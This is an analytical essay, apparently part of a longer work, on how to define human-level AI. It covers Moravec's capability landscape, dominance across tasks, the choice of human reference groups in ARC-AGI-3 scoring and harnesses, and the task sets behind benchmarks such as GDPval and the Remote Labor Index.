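Machine B is human-equivalent over these tasks because it beats the person in every column. Machine A folds too few shirts to qualify. These results don't require converting sums into shirts, since every comparison stays within one column. Each column only has to rank performances, which an ordinal scale can do, so counting shirts per day or replacing the chess ratings with ranks wouldn't change the results. Moravec could therefore define human equivalence without a unit of intelligence.

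But dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Machine A is better than machine B at sums and chess but worse at folding, so neither dominates the other. Machine A and the person are unranked for the same reason. Unranked pairs become more common as the list of tasks grows. If a separate coin toss decided which of two machines was better at each of n tasks, the chance that either dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/4 for three tasks and 1/512 for ten. Real abilities are not assigned by chance, and dominance is more likely when a machine that is better at one task tends to be better at the others.

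The criterion also doesn't measure how far a machine is from human level. Machine A's shortfall of 35 shirts an hour can't be subtracted from its lead of 1,300 rating points, because the units differ. Counting failed tasks doesn't help much, because the count depends on how the testers divide the tasks. Machine A fails one task in three, but with the same abilities it would fail two in four if the testers scored long-sleeved and short-sleeved shirts separately. Saying that a machine is 90 percent of the way to human level requires some way of combining the tasks, such as an average, and dominance does not provide one.

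Moravec's flood metaphor assumes more than dominance does, because water has a single level. If each skill has a height and each machine a level, a machine that has reached one skill must also have reached every lower one, and any two machines can be ranked. Individual machines do not work like this. Deep Blue, for example, played chess at world-champion level but could do almost nothing else.

The water therefore has to represent all machines together. When it covers the landscape, each task will have some machine that matches people at it. This is a weaker condition than the formula's, which requires one machine that matches people at every task. A chess computer, a calculator and a good folding robot would together cover the table above, though none of them would be human-equivalent. Engineers could connect the three, but many jobs require several skills at once, and a collection of specialized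 machines may not be able to do those jobs.

### What height measures

Moravec did not state in 1998 what makes one skill higher than another. His earlier numbers suggest that height is the computing power a machine needs to match people. On the 1991 figures, perception would then be a trillion times higher than arithmetic. Researchers can test this reading by looking for the smallest computer on which some program does as well as people at a given skill.

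Moravec's estimates of computing power do not follow the order of skills in his landscape. He rated Deep Blue's chess at 3 million MIPS, but in 2000 he wrote that robots with only 5,000 MIPS could be programmed for almost any simple chore. By these figures, championship chess needs 600 times as much computing power as chores, even though chess is a foothill in his landscape and the hand-eye coordination that chores require is a peak. He could have replied that a robot with the brainpower of a lizard would not do chores as well as a person. That reply would make the height of a skill depend on how well the machine must perform, and against whom. In 1991 he had considered a desktop computer of about 1 MIPS roughly equal to people at chess, presumably comparing it with players weaker than Kasparov.

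Heights measured in this way also fall whenever someone writes a better program. Modern chess software, for example, can play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 computer. So a machine can acquire a skill without more computing power.

Height could also simply mean how late machines acquire a skill. The claim that the water reaches higher places later would then be true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. If robots learned to fold shirts tomorrow, we would have to conclude that folding had been low all along. Moravec partly avoids this circularity because he published his labels in advance. However, only his labels for the peaks were real forecasts, because machines had already mastered the lowland skills by then and were mastering those in the foothills.

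The evolutionary argument offers an independent measure, the age of a skill. Sight is among the oldest human skills, so it should be among the last that machines match. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, after researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. People had often cited vision as an example of the paradox, but then they stopped. The example weakens the argument from age but supports Moravec's view of hardware, because the ideas behind these networks largely dated from the 1980s and became practical only with faster computers.

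Narayanan also argued that nobody had ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting share prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these tasks and concentrate on those that are easy for only people or only machines. Among the tasks they select, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are bound to look like opposites.

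### Reasoning and language

Theorem proving was already in the foothills of Moravec's landscape in 1998. Two years earlier, a program called EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. A computer running at 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate for the brain, would execute them in a second and a half.

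Computers took another thirty years to reach the hardest research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Mathematicians dispute the credit for the method. "Theorem proving" evidently covers tasks at very different heights in Moravec's landscape. Narayanan wrote in January that AI reasoning able to replace experts in scientific research was very much unsolved, but that is no longer true for a good deal of mathematics.

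Forecasting was not on Moravec's map. It resembles the tasks that Narayanan considered hard for both people and machines, since it requires judgement about elections, wars and markets, but machines have caught up with people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best programs finished in a statistical tie.

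Language is the bigger surprise, given the order in which Moravec expected robots to acquire skills. The table combines the dates in his 1991 essay with the computing power figures he gave in 2000.

| Expected | Computing power | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS | simple chores, following fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | learn from success and failure |
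| 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | rehearse tasks in simulation and explain their actions |
| 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec expected the first decade's robots to clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals. He expected the third decade's robots to be able to explain that they had put candles on the table because their owner liked candlelit dinners. Today any chatbot can discuss candlelit dinners, and some AI systems do original mathematics, but no robot on the market can be trusted with all the chores he expected in the first decade.

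Moravec expected reasoning programs to become superhuman in the same decades. He thought they would first need an orderly picture of the world from robots, because programs that reasoned from small, tidy sets of facts had no common sense. He did not foresee how much of that picture a program could get from text. Social interaction, one of his three peaks, has turned out to be much easier for machines than he expected, at least when it consists of conversation.

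### Legs and hands

Robots have also surpassed people at some kinds of locomotion. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds, and the best robot of the previous year took more than 12 seconds. In April of that year, another humanoid beat the human record for the half-marathon.

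In *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), sports scientists told AsiaOne that Tiangong Ultra did not run like Bolt or any other human. Its engineers had found a different way to make it fast, which weakens the assumption that old skills must be hard because they took so long to evolve. One of the robots that beat Bolt's time then ran into a wall, and Smith (2026) sensibly concluded in *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* that running fast and stopping safely are separate problems.

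Obstacles are harder still, at least for general-purpose models. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plan the movements of a simulated humanoid on an obstacle course. None of its five attempts reached the goal. A 30-second run required 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, so the simulation had to be paused for more than two and three quarter hours in total, and a real robot would have fallen over long before the run ended.

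AI performance is more uneven on hand-eye coordination than on the other peaks. On ten simulated tasks that mostly involved using one arm to pick up an object and place it somewhere, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. In the same team's tests on harder two-armed tasks, such as building a tower or folding clothes, it succeeded in 13 of 50. With simulated five-fingered hands, it scored 16.6 out of 100 on average, while a much smaller program trained on demonstrations of the tasks scored 44.2. The two together scored 61.6, with the smaller program supplying most of the movements.

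Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, tested six general-purpose models on ten simulated household tasks without any demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 44 successes in 100 trials. At its highest setting it put cream cheese and butter in a basket ten times out of ten, but it never put two mugs on two plates, and neither did any other model in 180 attempts. The controls were partly responsible, because the arm typically moved only about two thirds of the distance a model commanded. The score m(t) in the formula therefore measures the model together with its robot and software.

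Whether a machine matches people at a task also depends on how many tries it gets. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which the model could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model's success rate on RoboDojo, the set of tasks from which the Galbot Team took its two-armed tests, roughly tripled to 81.9 percent. The extra steps let it notice a failed grasp and try again. Real robots can retry less freely, because a dropped glass stays broken and motors wear out.

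*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with people on simulated tasks that require a robot to remember what it has seen. The model succeeded in 92.1 percent of 800 trials and people in 90.5 percent. It equalled or beat the human score on 13 of the 16 tasks, but it fails the dominance test because people did better on the other three. The people also worked through a different interface, and the simulator waited for the model while it computed.

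Results on physical robots are weaker. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) lists 33 trials with real arms, and one, stacking bowls, succeeded completely. The researchers stopped this test for safety reasons, so the trials are a poor guide to the success rate. The later, larger study with demonstrations used eight real robot set-ups and found that the model was good at grasping objects on a table but still had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

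Laundry combines all three. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket to ironing. A sprinter runs along a predictable track to a fixed finish line, whereas a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and picking up one corner moves the rest.

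Fung's comparison suggests that predictability matters more than the age of a skill. Narayanan similarly suggested that, in reasoning, machines improve fastest where they can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. Chess, formal proofs and sprinting provide such feedback, while laundry provides much less. Conversation fits this account badly, since nobody can score a conversation as a computer scores a chess game. But models had an enormous supply of human writing to learn from, and no comparable supply of data exists for hand movements.

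The broad order of Moravec's landscape has held up so far. Machines matched people first at arithmetic, then at chess, and have not yet fully matched them at hand-eye coordination. But the labels on the peaks and foothills are too coarse to be much use. Locomotion, for example, includes both running and stopping, and a robot can be able to outrun every human alive but unable to stop.

### When the peaks are covered

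Moravec wrote that once the flood covers the highest peaks, there will be machines that can interact as intelligently as any human on any subject, and the presence of minds in machines will become "self-evident". He believed that the evidence for a mind lies in what a machine does, not in how it is made, since a brain under a microscope doesn't look intelligent either.

This end point depends mostly on conversation, which is only one of the peaks. Machines already talk well on nearly any subject while robots still struggle to handle shirts, so many people get the impression that a machine has a mind long before machines match people at every task. Others talk to the same machines and don't get that impression. Dominance cannot settle whether a machine has a mind, because it establishes only that the machine scores at least as well as people.

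Moravec had seen the same disagreement over Deep Blue. Kasparov thought he was facing an "alien intelligence", while the engineers who built the machine saw a database of openings and endings, carefully tuned scoring rules and great speed. Moravec expected engineers to be the last to admit that robots have minds, because they know the mechanism best.

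## Which people the machine must match

The dominance test compares a machine's score m(t) with a human score h(t), but people differ, so whoever applies the test must choose whose score to use. The people whose performance a machine must match are its reference group. A robot that folds 20 shirts an hour might beat the median adult and lose to every worker in a laundry. Moravec's standard is even harder to meet than matching METR's experts, because a robot that does every job at least as well as people must at least equal the best person in each one.

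The choice of reference group affects whether current models are judged human-level. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with a human baseline drawn from members of the public. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the same model and five others real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Because the tasks differed as well as the people, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference group. ARC-AGI-3 alone allows a cleaner comparison, because its makers published enough about their human players to show what "human-level" would mean for several reference groups on the same games.

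### The games and the players

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded to test how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. It released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test has 135 games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Players can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. They are not told the rules or the goal. In a game called cd82, they must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner, and must discover this by pressing keys and watching what changes.

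The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers left letters, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games so that knowledge of a language or culture would not help. The games also wait for the player's next move, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation paid 458 members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco, although the number is 486 in the paper. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, but could restart the level they were on. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The one-attempt limit matters because the test is about learning, and someone playing a game for a second time already knows what the keys do.

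### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which is true because of how it chose them. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. It tested 414 candidates and ended up with 135.

Some difficult games will pass that test by luck. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a particular game. The chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is

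1 − 0.9¹⁰ − (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.26

or about one in four.

For 25 of the games, the foundation published how many people tried and how many succeeded. Its table adds up to 145 solves in 342 attempts, or about 42 percent. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Most players failed in 15 of the 25 games, so someone who matched the typical participant at every game would solve at most ten.

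Nobody in the study solved all the games, or could have, since a session covered only about nine. The "humans" who can solve 100 percent are the participants as a group, much as the water in Moravec's landscape represented all machines together.

The 42 percent figure probably understates what people could do if they kept trying. Across all the candidate games, half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, far short of the time limit. A participant who gave up on a hard game could earn the same $5 from an easier one. But the foundation probably raised the figure by excluding participants who rushed through games with little effort, and by counting a session as an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves.

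### The median of those who finished

A system's score also depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. Until April 2026, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. ARC Prize found that this baseline depended too much on luck, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it. The foundation therefore switched to the median player, and also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent so that very good results on most levels could make up for one poor one. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

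The median covers only players who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the slower of the two in the middle, so the baseline is 40 actions, set by the player who came third out of ten. If the six who failed counted as slower than everyone who finished, the median would fall among them and there would be no number of actions to report.

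This bias is greatest on the later levels. In the game ar25, nine of the ten players completed level 5, but only five completed level 8. The baseline is set by the median finisher, so on level 8 it reflects only the better half of the group. Across the public games, where 42 percent of attempts succeeded, the median finisher did better than about 79 percent of the people who tried. In bp35, only two people completed the last level, so the baseline player is the same under the new rule as under the old one.

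momom2, a critic on an internet forum, objected to taking the median from the successes alone and called the headline claim about humans and AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published both its rule and the replays that let other people see its effect. But momom2 is right that setting the baseline at 100 percent reveals nothing about how well people do on average.

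### Scoring a level

The score for a completed level is

level score = (baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

With the baseline of 40 actions, a system that takes 50 scores (40/50)² = 0.64, or 64 percent. If it takes 80 actions it scores 25 percent. A system that takes only 20 would get 400 percent, but the cap reduces this to 115. An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, although the paper's text also gives the maximum as 115.)

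Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth 5/15, so a system that never completes the fifth cannot score more than 67 percent on that game. The total score is the average across all games.

Squaring the ratio and capping the result make the test hard for people too. A player who takes half the baseline number of actions on one level and twice the baseline on another scores 115 and 25 percent. These average 70 if the levels have equal weight, even though the player was as far ahead on one as behind on the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. A machine that scored 50 percent there would be slightly better than the average tester but only halfway to the level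 ARC Prize calls human.

The paper also combines the fewest actions anyone took on each level into a "best first-run playthrough", which is at least as good as any real participant's. ARC Prize doesn't use this composite for scoring, but a strict reading of Moravec's criterion would require it as the baseline.

### What the harness does

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best model on it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers examined the attempts and concluded that much of the model's difficulty came from the harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it has during a test.

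Models like GPT-5.6 Sol reason privately before they reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model had access to a record of its moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record had room for about 40 pictures. A long game can take hundreds of moves.

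OpenAI ran the model again with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material that the official harness would have deleted. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

That result casts doubt on part of an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that models often completed a level without learning how the game worked, and it treated such failures as weaknesses of the models. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, then made no progress on the second. The harness probably caused some of these failures, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move will find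 it hard to apply a lesson to the next level. But the harness was not the whole problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average human tester when it could remember its reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for this model were retained reasoning and compaction.

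According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, at different reasoning effort settings. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since the model scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with effort set to "none".

At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

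Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent. TNW's earlier coverage had made the same mistake. The corrected figures still show an eightfold rise in two months.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with the results for the standard harness that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

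| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation doesn't name the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent in its list of results, but it was presumably an adapter, because the model scored lower with the standard harness. The list also includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.1 percent. The ranking depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard one and trails it by two with the adapters.

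### Which harness is fairer to compare with a person

ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the standard harness, and that a shared interface allows a consistent comparison between developers. This is a good reason to use the standard harness for ranking models. The adapter is better for comparing a model with a person, because the participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. They would surely have solved far fewer games if they had lost those thoughts after every move and kept only their notes.

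The match is still not exact, and most of the remaining differences favour the model. Participants had no scratch pad, while GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, with coordinates and lists of planned moves. Participants saw the grid as a picture, while the model received it as text, which gives the exact position of every cell but may make shapes harder to recognise.

People and models also had different reasons to save actions. ARC Prize counts actions but not thinking, so a model can reason at length before each action without lowering its score. The participants had a time limit and a bonus that depended on solving games, not on using few actions, so it often made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. If the foundation had paid them to use fewer actions, the baseline would probably have been lower and GPT-6 Astra would have beaten it on fewer than 96 percent of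 levels. The model would probably still have been ahead on most levels, since it used only about half as many actions.

Harnesses built for these particular games make the comparison harder to justify, because they add their designers' intelligence to the model's. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one other game from zero to 97.1 percent, but on a second the model scored zero with or without it. The paper takes this as evidence that such gains don't carry over to new problems.

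A later harness worked across the whole public set. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They first used Claude Opus 4.8, then replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. The human participants had only one attempt at each game and no computer to program, so they are the wrong baseline for this result. Programmers who could write code and try again would be a fairer reference group.

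### Human pay and machine costs

The foundation paid participants at least $115 a session for about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, which is about 27 times what participants were paid. The less successful run with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game.

This comparison slightly favors people, because they fail more often than the model. If they solve 42 percent of the games they try, each solved game costs about $35 including the bonus, and the model costs about ten times that. The calculation assumes that the 55 games, which the foundation keeps secret, are as hard for people as the public ones. The paper describes the secret games as significantly harder, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder.

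ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to run a brain at 20 watts would cost 0.6 cents per session, and suggested that this was closer to what an AI system's cost represents. But the price of using a model covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, and hiring a person costs more than the energy their brain uses. For someone choosing between a model and a person, the person's pay is the more useful comparison. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline player but cost much more, so whether it was more efficient depends on which of these is measured.

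### What makes a human baseline sound

ARC Prize's human study has faults, but it is more careful than most. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. It includes a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

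A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), found similar gaps in tests of models that answer questions about images. It examined reports on 101 such tests and found a human baseline in only 49. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one stated their screen resolution. Without these details, a reader can't know whether a model beat people who studied each picture or people who glanced at it on a low-resolution screen.

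Anyone building a baseline must first decide whom to recruit and how many. The people in ARC Prize's study lived near enough to San Francisco to attend, had 90 minutes free on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and were willing to come for about $130. The foundation calls them a "small uncontrolled panel", and they do not represent the world's adults. Ten people per game is also very few. If five of the ten solve a game, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from about 24 to 76 percent. The baseline on a late level may depend on the third-best of five people, so one different recruit could change it considerably.

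Pay affects how hard people try. A flat fee gives participants little reason to persist with a difficult problem, and a bonus for each success encourages them to look for easy ones, as some of ARC Prize's participants did. Dropping the sessions of people who made little effort is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but the baseline then describes only people who were trying. Testers should set the rule for exclusion before they see how it changes the result.

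The people and the machine should also receive the same information. ARC Prize did this well by giving both the same short prompt and list of available actions, and telling neither that the games were part of an ARC test. It treated them less equally in setting limits, stopping people after 30 minutes and models after five times the baseline number of actions. The limit on actions hardly affects the scores, because a system that needs five times as many actions as the baseline gets only 4 percent for the level.

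*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers must also report what resources these people could use and any differences between their test and the machine's. If there is no human baseline, developers must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. These requirements make it easier to see which people a claim compares the machine with, but they do not settle who the right comparison group is.

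The rule about resources matters more as people come to use AI in their ordinary work. Taking away a skilled worker's computer makes the comparison with a machine easier to interpret but less realistic. Workers who can use the model under test can copy its answer whenever it is better than their own. If they always knew when to do that, the model could tie with them but never beat them, however good it became. Researchers studying learning therefore have good reason to test people without tools, as ARC Prize did. A firm that wants to know whether a program can replace its clerks should compare it with clerks working as they normally do, with their usual software.

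## Which tasks must be matched

A firm that compares a program with its own clerks must still decide which tasks to give both. This task set can completely change the result. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals on 85 percent of one set of paid tasks and on 6 percent of another.

### Everything people do

Moravec's standard covered every human task, and so did early uses of "AGI". According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first meant a computer that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists two informal tests in this spirit in *What is AGI?* (2013). In the coffee test, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said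 in 2007 that no robot would ever do this. In the robot college student test, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

MIRI thought earning a degree was probably harder than making coffee. That now looks doubtful, since chatbots can do much of a student's written work while robots still have trouble with household chores. A robot that passes one test might fail the next, so no single task can represent all the others.

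Nobody can test a machine on every task people can do either, because the list has no end. A person can fold a shirt, fold it while talking on the telephone, or teach a six-year-old to fold it, and each of these is arguably a separate task. People also keep inventing tasks, such as writing instructions for chatbots, which nobody did for a living in 1998. Testers therefore have to use a sample, and whoever chooses it decides how often folding comes up compared with, say, arithmetic.

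If a definition required machines to match people at every activity, no machine could qualify, however able, because people give birth, inherit farms and visit their own grandchildren. Social tasks raise a milder version of the problem. A robot might say exactly what a good nurse would say to a frightened patient, and the patient might still prefer the nurse. If the score includes the patient's preference, the robot fails for a reason that has little to do with intelligence.

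### Cognitive tasks only

Many researchers therefore restrict the set to mental work. Hassabis asks for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can, and a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The motive is partly practical. According to Science News, robotics lagged behind computing, so most of the field narrowed AGI to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. These changes made the standard for AGI easier to meet, whereas people often accuse AI sceptics of making it harder.

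It is hard to decide which tasks count as cognitive. A surgeon's work, for example, is difficult to divide into mental and manual parts. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks like locomotion. Moravec would probably have agreed.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains how the company chose occupations for GDPval, its test of paid work. Its researchers took task lists from O*NET, a US government database, and sorted the tasks into knowledge work and physical work. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks involved no physical work. Registered nurses, concierges and shipping clerks all qualified. Because the rule counts tasks rather than hours, an occupation can qualify even if its workers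 spend most of the day doing physical work. GDPval asks for products such as a nursing care plan, and even a perfect plan would not show that a model can do a nurse's physical tasks, such as inserting a drip.

"Anything a person can do at a computer" is a clearer boundary, but which tasks it includes depends on how employers organise the work. A doctor's advice counts as computer work if given by video, but not if the same advice is given in a consulting room.

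### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace Turing's conversation test. To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. The sample jobs on one of his lecture slides include manual work, such as housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, as well as computer programmer and receptionist.

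Jobs have advantages as a task set. Employers have already listed them, decided what counts as acceptable work and set the pay for it. The list is also long and varied enough that no machine could pass with only one narrow skill.

OpenAI's charter also uses paid work as its measure, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's definition because a machine must outperform people rather than just do the job, but looser because it only has to do so for most of the work.

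"Most" could refer to occupations, workers or wages. In a town with 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $100,000, a program that could do only the programmers' jobs would cover one of the two occupations, 40 percent of the workers and 69 percent of the wages. It would meet the charter's standard if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by occupations or workers.

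The measure also shifts when machines succeed. If the program does the town's programming for almost nothing, employers soon pay almost nothing for programming, and nearly all the town's wages go to cleaners. The program has lost no ability, but the share of valuable work it can do has fallen from 69 percent to almost zero. Farm machinery had a similar effect on a larger scale. It now does much of the work that most people did in 1800, but nobody thinks it has automated most of today's economy. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that the charter's definition can't be assessed because the set of tasks keeps growing. Testers can avoid both problems by fixing the list of tasks at a particular date, as OpenAI did with wage data from May 2024, though the list then slowly becomes outdated.

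A task set limited to paid work leaves out everything people do without pay. It includes a nanny's childcare but not a parent's, although both require the same skill.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's researchers built GDPval from the nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each industry, they chose up to five occupations that met the 60 percent rule and had the highest total wages, for a total of 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment maker, and another is to reply to a question about a retirement savings plan.

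Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's work is at least as good. The best model scored just under 50 percent in September 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

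On this kind of scale, human level is below 100 percent. A model exactly as good as the experts would win as often as it lost, so with ties on 14 percent of tasks it would score 57 percent (43 percent wins plus 14 percent ties). A score of 84.9 percent means the judges preferred the expert's work only about one time in seven.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, collected projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. In one, a jeweller's client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a one-minute cartoon advertisement. Human judges compare the AI's work on each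 project with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

The best automation rate was 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1 percent in July, but that doesn't correspond to a whole number of projects. The table compares the two tests, with average times from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

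| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240, from completed freelance projects |
| Usual product | documents and spreadsheets | designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

### Why the scores differ so much

The freelance projects take people four times as long, but this may not explain the difference in scores, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on its longer projects than on its shorter ones. Brand and Burnham also describe a third test, APEX-Agents, with tasks from banking, consulting and law that take only about two hours. Its developers used AI models to help make the tasks harder and hid the useful files among irrelevant ones. In February 2026 the best model scored 30 percent on APEX-Agents, while the best GDPval score was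 74 percent.

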